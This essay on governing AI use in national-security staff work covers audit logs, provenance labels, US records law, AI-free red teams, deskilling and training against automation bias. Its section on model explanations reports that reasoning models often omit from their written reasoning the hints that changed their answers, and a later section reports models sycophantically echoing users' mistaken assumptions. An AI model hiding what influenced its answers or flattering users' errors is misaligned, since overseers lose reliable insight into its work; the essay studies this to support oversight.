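If three models answer a question and an officer combines parts of two answers, someone may later need to know which model wrote the sentence that a commander relied on. The system therefore has to record what it did, the organisation has to keep the record for as long as the law requires, and the writer of the paper has to tell the reader which parts came from AI. These tasks are separate, so a headquarters might log every prompt and keep the logs for decades but still give the commander a paper that doesn't show which parts came from AI.

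### What a log needs to contain

Suppose an undersea cable to an allied island fails while a foreign cargo ship is nearby. An officer at a naval headquarters asks a language model for options, edits the answer and sends the commander one page. The options are to board the ship, to shadow it, or to ask the country where it is registered for permission to inspect it. The page begins: "The ship dragged its anchor across the cable." Two weeks later, investigators establish that the ship crossed the cable 90 minutes after the cable failed. They want to know how the mistake got onto the page.

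| Field | Entry in the log | What investigators could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, version 3.2 | Whether a fault discovered later in version 3.2 affected this paper |
| Hidden instructions, which the supplier or headquarters adds to every prompt | "Offer exactly three options" | Why the model did not suggest waiting for more evidence |
| Prompt | "A cargo ship has cut the cable. What can we do?" | That the officer had already assumed the ship was responsible |
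| Retrieved documents | Tracking report 22, original version | Whether the ship's position came from a report or the model invented it |
| Tool calls | One search, limited to reports issued before 20:00 | Why the model never saw the correction issued at 20:50 |
| Settings | Temperature 1, one answer | Whether a second run might easily have come out differently |
| Output | "The ship probably dragged its anchor across the cable" | Which words came from the model |
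| Human edits | The officer deleted "probably" at 21:25 | Who turned a guess into a fact |
| Approver | A captain, 21:40, "text read, sources not checked" | Who accepted the paper, and after what checks |

The full log shows that people and software both contributed to the mistake. The officer asked a loaded question, the search stopped too early, the officer removed a qualifying word, and the captain approved the page without looking at the reports. If investigators had only the finished paper and the name of the model, they would probably blame the model for stating a guess as a fact, although the officer did that. Logging the prompt, the output and a justification, as Solomon proposes, would have exposed the loaded question and the removed word, but not the correction that the search missed.

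The log has to preserve the text that the model received rather than just a link, because a link to report 22 would now open the corrected version. It also has to preserve the model's answer, because a rerun may produce different words and the supplier may have withdrawn version 3.2.

The commander needs much less than this. A provenance label, meaning a mark that tells the reader which parts of a document came from AI, from which model and from what sources, could fit in four lines:

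> Model A drafted the first paragraph and all three options, using tracking report 22 and two other reports. A staff officer edited the draft, but nobody has checked it against the reports. The log number is 0417.

The third sentence is the most useful because a commander who reads it can have someone look up the ship's position before ordering a boarding. This would take a few minutes and might well reveal the correction.

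### Why a model's explanation is poor evidence

Investigators cannot reliably learn why the model blamed the ship by reading the reasoning it wrote before its answer, or by asking it afterwards. The model generates that reasoning one word at a time, like the rest of its text, and the reasoning does not record the calculations that determined each word. If someone later asks for an explanation, the model writes a plausible one, much as it would for a decision it had never made.

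Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to some of the multiple-choice questions they gave the models, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, but AISI found that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out any working, which gives little reason to expect that written reasoning has become more complete. A staff officer who mentions the commander's preferred option in a prompt gives the model a similar hint.

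The model's reasoning still belongs in the log because it sometimes reveals a mistake, but investigators should treat it as a lead and test it by changing one input at a time. They could run the cable question 20 times with the original report and 20 times with the correction added. If the model blamed the ship in 18 of the first 20 answers and 2 of the second 20, the missing correction caused most of the difference, whatever reasons the model gave. They could also rerun the question with a neutral prompt. These tests are possible only if the log includes the model version, hidden instructions, documents and settings.

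### What agencies must keep

The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately and keep the records. The National Archives' memo *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how the act applies to AI. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the memo to 21 August 2026.

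Whether material from a language model session is a federal record depends on what staff do with it, for instance whether they rely on it in a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency's system. An answer that an employee never uses is probably not a record, and neither is a log that someone keeps only as a memory aid. Text on a supplier's platform may not count as "received" by the agency. A commercial model is not itself a record unless the agency has significantly modified it.

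If the officer in the cable case saved the model's answer in the headquarters' system, the answer would probably be a record because it went into an official paper. The prompt's status is less certain. The National Archives treats saved prompts as likely records if staff circulate them or use them for official purposes beyond personal convenience, but an officer might never save the prompt.

Even material that counts as a record may not survive. Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. They may destroy a "transitory" record, one they need for less than 180 days and have no legal or financial duty to keep, when they no longer need it. A headquarters could plausibly classify the prompt and the draft answer as intermediary records and legally delete them, so investigators might find only the finished page two weeks later.

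This leniency is sensible insofar as agencies have long been free to discard rough notes that nobody circulated or relied on, and keeping every exchange with a chatbot would make the important ones hard to find. But deleting a model's log destroys more of the evidence than deleting an officer's notes would, because an officer can usually explain years later, however imperfectly, what they read and why they believed it, which a model cannot do.

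Each agency decides which AI material counts as a record, and can consider its own needs when doing so. A headquarters could therefore keep the log of any crisis paper for as long as it keeps the paper. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* gives some support to this, advising agencies to decide according to risk which prompts, inputs and sources to keep. It also warns that AI systems generally lack proper record-keeping functions, so staff can't rely on the chatbot's own history as the record. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require records of how systems select targets, but that requirement would not cover the cable paper.

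### What binds the president's own staff

If a National Security Council aide has a model condense the cable paper for the president, the Presidential Records Act of 1978 applies instead of the Federal Records Act, which has never covered presidential records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026). The 1978 act makes the official papers of presidents and their staff public property and requires the president to see that deliberations and decisions are "adequately documented". The aide could reasonably conclude that the summary must be kept. It is harder to say whether the prompt must be kept too, because the National Archives memo deals only with agencies' records.

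In spring 2026 the White House stopped treating even the general duty as binding. On 1 April the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch customarily follows, declared the 1978 act unconstitutional. It argued that Congress has no power over presidential papers, which presidents had owned until the 1970s. The next day the White House counsel's office made preservation voluntary and told staff not to keep text messages except in narrow circumstances. This account comes from *Watchdogs, Historians Urge Appeals Court to Uphold Order Blocking Trump's Evasion* (2026) by American Oversight, one of the groups that sued.

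In *Freedom of the Press Foundation v. Trump*, a federal judge ordered White House offices to comply with the act in full from 26 May (Bates, 2026). Staff who conduct official business on Signal, WhatsApp or similar apps must copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. The order does not mention chatbots, so it is unclear whether a private ChatGPT account counts as a messaging account. Even if it does not, an aide's exchange with a chatbot could be a presidential record that the aide must preserve.

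In a companion case, Bates found that Congress probably had authority to pass the act, partly because the constitution lets it make rules for federal property. But he did not extend the order to the president or vice president, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026). If the president personally asked a chatbot how to respond to the cable failure, the act would apply under Bates's interpretation, but no court order would require him to keep the exchange.

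The government appealed. At an October hearing, judges pressed its lawyer on where a president's authority over official papers would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The appeals court had apparently not ruled by early December, so the order still binds the staff. Even if the act survives, the public must wait at least five years after a presidency ends to see the records.

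### What intelligence analysts must tell readers

Intelligence agencies have stricter rules about informing readers. In *Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, requires analysts to identify the sources and methods behind their judgements and to describe how good the sources are. These standards grew out of a reform law that drew on the inquiries into the 9/11 attacks and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, according to the Belfer Center (2024) at Harvard.

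ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets rules for how analysts document their sources. With some exceptions, every version of a covered report must contain sourcing information. Analysts combine citations with descriptions of source quality and a summary of the sources as a whole. Suppose a CIA analyst had written the cable paper. A citation of tracking report 22 would let a reader find the report, but would not reveal that a model had chosen it and missed the correction. ICD 203 would require the analyst to disclose the model's role if the agency reads "methodologies" broadly enough to include a chatbot.

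A supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, removes some of that doubt. ODNI revised it in December 2024 to cover AI tools, Federal News Network reported. Analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed, according to Pangea Research, which publishes guidance for people who work with open sources. Pangea compares this to citing a human source, where a reader would want to know the person's access and record of accuracy. If a source changes quickly and shaped a report's conclusions, the agency must keep a copy for at least a year. That rule would have preserved the original version of report 22 if it had come from a commercial ship-tracking service. But the standard covers public and commercial information, so it would not apply to a model that summarised secret intercepts.

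The broadest labelling rule is in Intelligence Community Directive 505, signed three days before President Trump took office. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, for example with a watermark. They must also be able to audit their AI systems, register each model centrally, and trace data from input to output as far as practicable. The warning rule in the 2024 Framework, since rescinded, covered only reports "based solely on AI outputs", so an analyst who rewrote one sentence could argue that the report was exempt, but would still have had to label it under ICD 505.

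No public document seems to settle how much of ICD 505 remains in force. The directive states that it advances the aims of NSM-25, and its risk-management section borrows heavily from the Framework, so an official could treat it as "associated guidance" that NSPM-11 cancelled. However, its legal authority comes from statutes and an older executive order. ODNI also left the labelling rule in place when it amended the directive to reflect Trump's January 2025 orders on other subjects. The rule may well have survived.

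| Rule | Intelligence agencies | Other military staff | President's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Records Act | Applies | Applies | Does not apply to presidential records |
| Presidential Records Act | Does not apply to agency records | Does not apply to agency records | Applies, by court order while the appeal continues |
| ICD 203 and ICD 206 | Apply | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| ICD 505's labelling rule | Applied; present status unclear | Did not apply | Did not apply |
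| The 2024 Framework's warning rule | Rescinded | Rescinded | Never applied |

ODNI's *ICD 203* covers only intelligence agencies and any offices that the president or senior officials formally add to that group. It therefore doesn't require a White House aide who uses a model to condense a CIA report to keep the report's sources, caveats and label, and neither does the 2024 Framework.

### Secrecy, leaks and volume

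A log is a security risk because it collects the questions a government is asking and the options it has rejected. A rival that stole the cable log would learn which ships the navy was tracking, and might mistake a discarded option to sink the cargo ship for a real plan. ICD 505 allows agencies to omit the label when operations, sources or security require it. A headquarters has less reason to omit the log, because it can classify the log as highly as the most secret document the model read, record everyone who opens it, and print only its reference number on the paper. These steps wouldn't stop a determined insider, but the reports and the finished paper carry the same risk, and governments still write them.

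A large organisation can store all its AI logs, but it cannot have people routinely read them all. Suppose GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users each send 20 prompts a week, and each exchange, including its documents, takes up 100 kilobytes. The logs would grow by about 4 terabytes a week, which is cheap to store. At one minute per exchange, reading a week's logs would take about 670,000 hours, the work of more than 16,000 full-time staff. A headquarters could delete most logs after a few months, keep those used to prepare papers that reached a decision-maker, and have reviewers read a random sample of the logs it keeps.

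### Officials who avoid the log

Officials who expect a record to embarrass them may use a tool that doesn't make one. Bates had to write a rule about Signal and WhatsApp because a preservation rule for official accounts is of little use if officials talk elsewhere. An officer could also avoid the record by using a private chatbot on a phone, and might prefer to do so for a loaded prompt.

The National Archives notes that some products let the user switch off the audit trail. An approved system for crisis work shouldn't offer that choice. Staff may also fear the log, which is a harder problem. In the National Archives' main example of an audit trail that becomes a federal record, a security department uses it to investigate an employee. Staff who hear mainly about cases like that have a reason to ask their riskiest questions on another device. Agencies could promise to open the logs only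 after an incident or for random checks, and not to use them to judge performance, but they would have to give up some supervision to make the promise credible.

Avoidance also makes the label less reliable, because an officer who used a private tool is unlikely to declare it. An unlabelled paper is then weaker evidence that a person wrote it, and a commander who trusts unlabelled papers more may reward officers who hid their use of AI.

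### Do readers pay attention to labels?

Readers might ignore labels, or might reject sound work because of them. Experiments on the public have found signs of both. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Participants marked down headlines labelled "AI-generated" because they assumed that AI had produced them without human supervision.

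Gallegos and colleagues found no such penalty in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). About 1,600 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. The researchers told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, even though nearly everyone believed them.

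The results may differ because readers have little besides the source by which to judge a headline, while an argument gives them reasons they can weigh. If so, a label on the cable paper might make a commander doubt the ship's reported position, which someone can check, without making the case for boarding less persuasive. This is only a guess, because neither experiment tested officials, who read as part of their job and are accountable for their decisions.

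The headline experiment suggests that a label should describe what people did as well as what the model did, because "AI-generated" encourages readers to assume that no person was involved. The label should also be specific. As more staff use models, nearly every paper may qualify for a general "AI-assisted" label, which would then not help the commander decide which papers to doubt.

A defence ministry could test labels in an exercise at little expense. It would give officers the same staff paper, containing a few planted errors, and randomly assign each officer a version with no label, a bare "AI-assisted" label, or a label listing the unchecked claims. The organisers should count both the errors officers catch and the true statements they reject, because a label that made officers distrust everything would look effective if only the caught errors were counted.

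## Can analysis without AI and human-only red teams be preserved?

A commander can learn what the staff would have concluded without a model only if someone does the analysis without one. A label on a paper shows only that a model helped to write it. A government could keep a standing group that works without AI and reports to leaders separately, or it could require all analysts to record their own judgement before they see a model's. Both designs need people who can still do the analysis themselves, and reports that no model has already interpreted for them.

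### How the two designs would work

Suppose a neighbouring state calls up its reservists, and the government wants to know whether it will attack within two weeks. The main staff use language models as usual. Meanwhile, five analysts in a separate office read the original reports, agree on a probability and write their reasons on one page, all without seeing the main staff's paper. They send the page straight to the leader's office. The leader reads both papers, along with a short reply from the main staff on each point of disagreement.

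The same five people could also act as a red team, a group assigned to attack a plan or assessment and argue the opposing case. The leader needs to know whether they were asked to do that or to give their honest estimate. An honest estimate that differs from the main paper is a warning, whereas a red team would have disagreed whatever the evidence.

The rule that analysts record their own judgement before seeing the model's needs no separate office. An analyst enters a probability, the reports that matter most and the evidence that would change their mind. Software locks the entry and then shows the model's answer. The analyst can revise the estimate but must give a reason. An analyst who starts at 30%, sees a model estimate of 70% and finishes at 60% has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the model's estimate, or 75% of the way.

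Without the first entry, a reviewer would see only that the analyst and the model roughly agreed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) criticises a common measure of reliance for failing to separate people who followed the AI from people who already held the same view. An agency would want to know how far its analysts moved towards the model when it later proved right and how far when it proved wrong, because moving towards it isn't a fault in itself.

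### What "without AI" has to mean

A group that refused any material AI had processed might have little to read, because software may process much of the intelligence before it reaches a person. A workable definition of "analysis without AI" would allow only some of this processing.

| What AI did | Could the group use the result? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribed or translated a report | Yes | A linguist checks the passages on which the conclusion depends |
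| Selected which reports to pass on | Yes | The group also reads a random sample of the rejected ones |
| Summarised reports | No | The group reads the originals |
| Drafted judgements, explanations or options | No | The group may see them after it has finished |

An intercepted sentence could mean "we will respond" or "we would have to respond", and a model translating it has to choose one. A linguist can check the few sentences the argument depends on without retranslating thousands of others.

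Selection is harder to check. If one in a hundred rejected reports is relevant, a random sample of 300 will very probably include one, but if only one in 10,000 is, the chance is about 3%. Sampling can therefore reveal a filter that regularly discards relevant reports, but it will rarely recover a single lost report. The group also depends on provenance labels, since without them its members can't tell a model's summary from an original.

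Israel's experience shows why access to original sources matters. Its military intelligence service has a Review Department to challenge the service's assessments. A former deputy foreign minister argues in The Jerusalem Post that the department was too small to handle the flow of information and had to rely mainly on finished summaries. Its staff therefore saw the evidence through the same interpretations they were supposed to question. The problem would be the same if a language model had written the summaries instead of people.

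Reading originals takes time. During the second Palestinian uprising, a reviewer, Yossi Ben Ari, spent about a month alone reading all the intelligence on whether Yasser Arafat had started it. He found no proof that Arafat had, which contradicted the view of the service's leaders. *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate", Maarachot, 2023), a book by David Siman-Tov, David Sternberg and Doron Matza on the department, describes the case.

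A crisis can leave too little time for analysts working without AI to read every report. At five minutes a report, five analysts dividing the work could read 300 reports in five hours, but 3,000 would take them 50 hours. With a two-hour deadline, they could read about 120, and they should list those on the page they give the leader.

### Devil's advocates in Israel and the United States

Israel set up the department after Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise in October 1973. A commission of inquiry found that national leaders had received only one assessment, from military intelligence, and called for more independent sources of analysis.

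The Maarachot book describes several of the department's methods. The best known is to take the prevailing view, state the exact opposite and build a complete case for it, leaving out any evidence that doesn't fit. The reviewers need not believe the case they make, just as a lawyer need not believe a client. In another method, which the book calls the "shadow", reviewers use all the intelligence and report what they really think. An AI-free group that writes its own estimate would be using the shadow method.

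Both methods require a claim clear enough to dispute, and intelligence papers often lack one. The book gives the example of an assessment that war has become more likely because of the risk of miscalculation. The writer can claim to have been right if war breaks out, and can otherwise say that the assessment never called war likely. A rule that analysts record a judgement first would allow the same evasion, so it should also require a number and a date.

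There is little evidence on whether the department improved Israel's assessments. Siman-Tov, Sternberg and Matza, who had help from its past and present members, note that it has survived for almost five decades but that heads of the research bodies it reviews have doubted its value. They also ask whether it should be judged by how often it was right. It did not prevent the surprise of 7 October 2023. The Jerusalem Post article attributes this failure to its position under the intelligence chief, who had power over the careers of the officers criticising his service. The chief strengthened the unit after the attack. One failure cannot show that the department was useless, since a surprise it helped to avert would have left little trace, but it does show that a country can have an official devil's advocate and still hold on to a false assumption.

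The 1973 war also embarrassed American intelligence. CIA director William Colby wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus, and his staff spent more than a year on proposals. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how senior officials resisted. They said that a person playing a role drifts towards extreme positions, that many papers were due too soon to be challenged, and that policymakers would not know what to do with a second opinion nobody believed. Many thought analysts should question their own work instead. A compromise of February 1975 would have appointed a senior officer as devil's advocate for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

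Siman-Tov and his co-authors argue that analysts cannot be left to challenge themselves, because people protect their own conclusions. The American record gives this argument some support, since the study for Colby observed that the arrangements managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have a real effect.

Within two days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet ordered the creation of the Red Cell, a small, permanent unit to challenge the agency's thinking. It sat outside the main analytic offices and wrote papers meant to provoke thought rather than give an authoritative view. Clement writes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that most of its members were CIA analysts and that others have since joined for temporary tours. Marchio calls the cell a success but gives no measure of its effect. The cell already existed when US agencies wrongly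 concluded that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Temporary tours would still suit an AI-free group, because they would spread the practice of working from original sources and let members return to their old offices rather than build a whole career on criticism.

### Team B

Outside reviewers can avoid an agency's habits of thought, but whoever selects them can also determine what they conclude. In 1976 a board of presidential advisers thought that the CIA and other intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet strategic weapons. It persuaded the CIA's new director, George H. W. Bush, to let three outside panels, together known as Team B, examine the same data. One panel studied Soviet air defences, another studied missile accuracy, and the third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives.

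The technical panels worked well. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found that these panels and the government's analysts had learned from each other. The committee was much harsher about the panel on objectives. Its members represented only one part of the range of opinion, so choosing them had settled the outcome in advance. The panel also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when it was supposed to write new ones. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Somebody then leaked one-sided accounts to the press. Senator Gary Hart went further than the committee and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker.

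The committee did not judge whose estimate was right. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) examines a prominent fear in Team B's report, that Moscow was seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike. It argues that such an attack would have been so uncertain that the theoretical ability probably could not have brought political gains. The introduction to Team B's report in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends the team, arguing that some of the faults it criticised, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation, persist in American assessments.

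An AI-free group could go wrong in a similar way if its members volunteered because they distrust AI. They might look for disagreements with the main paper to prove the group is needed. Rotating ordinary staff through the group would reduce this risk. The committee's own remedy was to keep using outside critics but draw them from a broad range of views and supervise them more closely.

### Does it matter whether dissenters mean it?

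*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared real disagreement with assigned disagreement in an experiment with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, while in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. The researchers checked whether each group sought mainly information that supported its favourite option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

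The experiment measured how people searched for information, not whether they made better decisions, and its groups were not handling a crisis. Still, its results support using a group that reaches its own conclusion over one ordered to oppose the staff's. They also suggest that asking a language model to play devil's advocate has limits, because that dissent is also assigned.

Sincere dissenters can still be ignored if they are junior. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) recounts a 1950s experiment on Navy bomber crews in which one member knew the right answer to a problem. Crews accepted it 94% of the time when that member was the pilot, 80% when it was the navigator and 63% when it was the gunner. The article also describes research in which people who made more challenging statements suffered for it, even if they were experts. An AI-free group therefore needs a senior head with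 direct access to the leader, and it should save its challenges for the most important questions. The three conditions in Colby's abandoned compromise would be a good way to choose those questions.

### Judging before or after the model

Researchers often have people make a judgement, read AI advice and then judge again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this sequence and also records people's confidence before and after the advice. The method shows how much the advice changed their minds, but it can't show whether judging first improves the final answer, because every participant judges first.

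*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) recommends software that encourages people to try a problem before getting AI help. The recommendation is based on an experiment with logic puzzles, in which people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was removed than people who had not asked. But those who asked may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with.

The rule could also backfire. An analyst who has recorded a 30% estimate may defend it against a model that is right, or may enter a careless figure to see the model's answer sooner. An agency could test this by having half its analysts judge first and half read the model's answer first, on past cases with known outcomes. Even if the final answers were equally good, the rule would leave a record of what analysts thought unaided, which investigators could not reconstruct later.

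### Do people lose the skill?

The most direct evidence comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave people fraction problems and randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant, which they then removed without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who never had it. That gap was probably too large, because more poor performers were excluded from the group without AI. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this problem and produced a smaller gap, with 71% solved by those who had used the assistant and 77% by those who hadn't.

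How people had used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may already have differed in other ways. A session of about 15 minutes on fractions is also very different from years of intelligence work, and people who have just lost a tool may do worse because they are discouraged, not because they are less able.

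Medicine offers evidence on experienced professionals. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), covered four Polish centres that introduced software to spot growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. Its 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. The study looked only at procedures done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

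The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. Patients differed between the periods, and although the researchers adjusted for known differences, others may remain. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection from critics that the average number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

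A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The margin of error allows a fall to about 23%, so the trial is evidence against a large loss but does not rule out a moderate one. The software had not improved these doctors' results while they used it, so they may never have depended on it.

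None of this shows that analysts who use language models forget how to analyse, but an intelligence agency could test whether they do. The Polish and Norwegian researchers could look for a decline only because they had results from before the software arrived. An agency could give its analysts a few old cases to work through without a model each year, starting while many still remember working that way.

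### The cost, and what people would miss

A human-only group will overlook things that a model would have caught. Five people with 3,000 reports and a deadline, for example, will miss some of what is in them. In a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, which Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it, though a trial at Zhou's hospital showed no benefit.

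The group can still be useful if its mistakes differ from the model's. As an invented example, suppose a model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and the group on 20%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Both will be wrong on 4.4% of questions, so the group will expose 56% of the model's errors. A second model as accurate as the first, with an error correlation of 0.8, would expose only 18%. But the group will also raise many false alarms. It will disagree with the model on about 21% of questions, and the model will be right in roughly three-quarters of those cases. A leader who always sided with the group would therefore do worse than one who always followed the model, so disagreement is better treated as a reason to go back to the evidence. An agency would have to measure its own error rates and correlations.

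A mixed design would catch some of what the analysts miss. They finish and lock their paper, and a model then checks it against all the reports. The model lists unsupported claims, reports that suggest a different conclusion and explanations the analysts didn't consider. The analysts decide what to change, and the leader's office keeps both versions. An objection is easy to judge if it cites a report that somebody can open. General doubts deserve less weight, because a model told to find faults will usually produce some. Having people criticise a model's draft would be faster, but they would start from the model's framing of the problem.

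The separate group need not delay the main paper if both start at the same time, but it takes skilled people away from other work in a crisis, when every office is short of them. Analysts need only a few minutes each to follow the rule of recording a judgement first, so it would suit routine papers. The group could be kept for decisions such as whether to mobilise.

Leaders may ignore a human-only group even if it is preserved. The Maarachot book warns that a review unit that publishes too little is forgotten, while one that writes about everything devalues its work. Requiring the main staff to reply would at least make someone read what the group writes, though no procedure can make a leader take it seriously.

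### Current rules do not protect human-only work

A 2004 US law, quoted by Marchio, made the director of national intelligence responsible for alternative analysis, "commonly referred to as 'red team analysis'". The wording doesn't reserve the task for people, so an agency could have a model write the opposing case. The founders of Israel's Review Department and the Red Cell had no reason to exclude language models, which didn't exist yet. The Jerusalem Post article proposes an independent Israeli review body with access to raw intelligence, but one equipped with AI to cope with the volume.

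American policy now pushes towards more use of AI, and NSPM-11 does not provide for a channel without it. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy penalises exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. A headquarters that ran one to test whether its staff could still work unaided would therefore risk its funding, unless the Pentagon exempted such tests.

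## Does training leaders and staff in the limits of models work?

A group that works without AI can examine only a few decisions, so for most papers a government relies on the people who write and read them to notice a model's mistakes. Training is the usual proposal for making them better at this. In experiments, short lessons have sometimes changed how people question a model but have done much less to stop them from accepting its wrong answers.

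### What people would need to learn

Suppose a language model tells a staff officer that a neighbouring state has moved 12 bombers to an airfield near the border. The officer should remember that the model may have invented the number, however confident the sentence sounds.

Asking a model to explain its answer can make people more likely to rely on it when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether those were right or wrong. They were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An officer who is told by a model that bombers have moved should therefore ask which report the claim comes from, and read it, instead of asking the model for its reasoning.

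Officers also need to know how much their own words shape a model's answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people with little chatbot experience rank items for survival in an emergency, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and then rank them again. People who started with a worse ranking got worse advice, with about one extra wrong item in the model's list for every four extra in their own first list. Similarly, an officer who mentions a suspicion that war is near may get back a paper built around that suspicion.

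An instructor could explain all this in an hour, but people who know it may still forget it at work, so training can also include practice. In an exercise with planted errors, instructors alter some of the model's answers and see who notices. In a rehearsal, a leader receives a flawed paper during a mock crisis and has to decide whether to act on it. Most of the experiments below test short lessons, and there seems to be no published trial of rehearsals with national leaders.

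### Short lessons and warnings

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned some final-year school students to read a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They followed the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text made no significant difference to that rate. According to a University of Warwick summary, the text made students ignore more of the correct recommendations.

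Warnings can do similar harm. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI that became less accurate during the task. Urging people to be sceptical tended to worsen their performance, the German research centre TRR 318 reports in *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* General suspicion can lead people to reject true claims along with false ones. As a rough example, if a paper contains 90 true claims and 10 false ones, an officer who strikes out half of the false claims and a fifth of the true ones removes 5 errors and 18 facts.

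Lessons that teach a specific habit have done somewhat better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested 116 pupils on a science task two days after a two-hour workshop. Trained pupils were less likely to accept vague prompts, asked more follow-up questions when a prompt was likely to produce an inadequate answer, and scored higher on the task.

Koyuturk and colleagues taught about half of their participants to leave their own assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence. Compared with general advice on prompting, this training cut by about three-quarters the odds that the model would place a person's wrong items at the same ranks. But the model still repeated about as many wrong items overall, and people's final rankings did not significantly improve. With 60 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

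More training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, and the rest scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, so if the unaltered recommendations did no harm, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

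The trial shows that people can still make serious mistakes by following a model, even after a fairly long course. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

Raising the stakes by paying people for accuracy has helped only a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model chosen because it was usually wrong on the questions. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the model and 9% when they could consult it. Paying for correct answers raised the 9% to 16%.

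None of these results shows whether a lesson still works after several months. That matters because an official might take a course in January and face a crisis in October.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

The largest study of automation bias in a national security task suggests that a little knowledge of AI may increase reliance on it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

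They also measured each person's familiarity with AI, factual knowledge of it, and experience with using AI or programming. The table gives the estimated chance that a person changed their answer after getting advice from AI.

| AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
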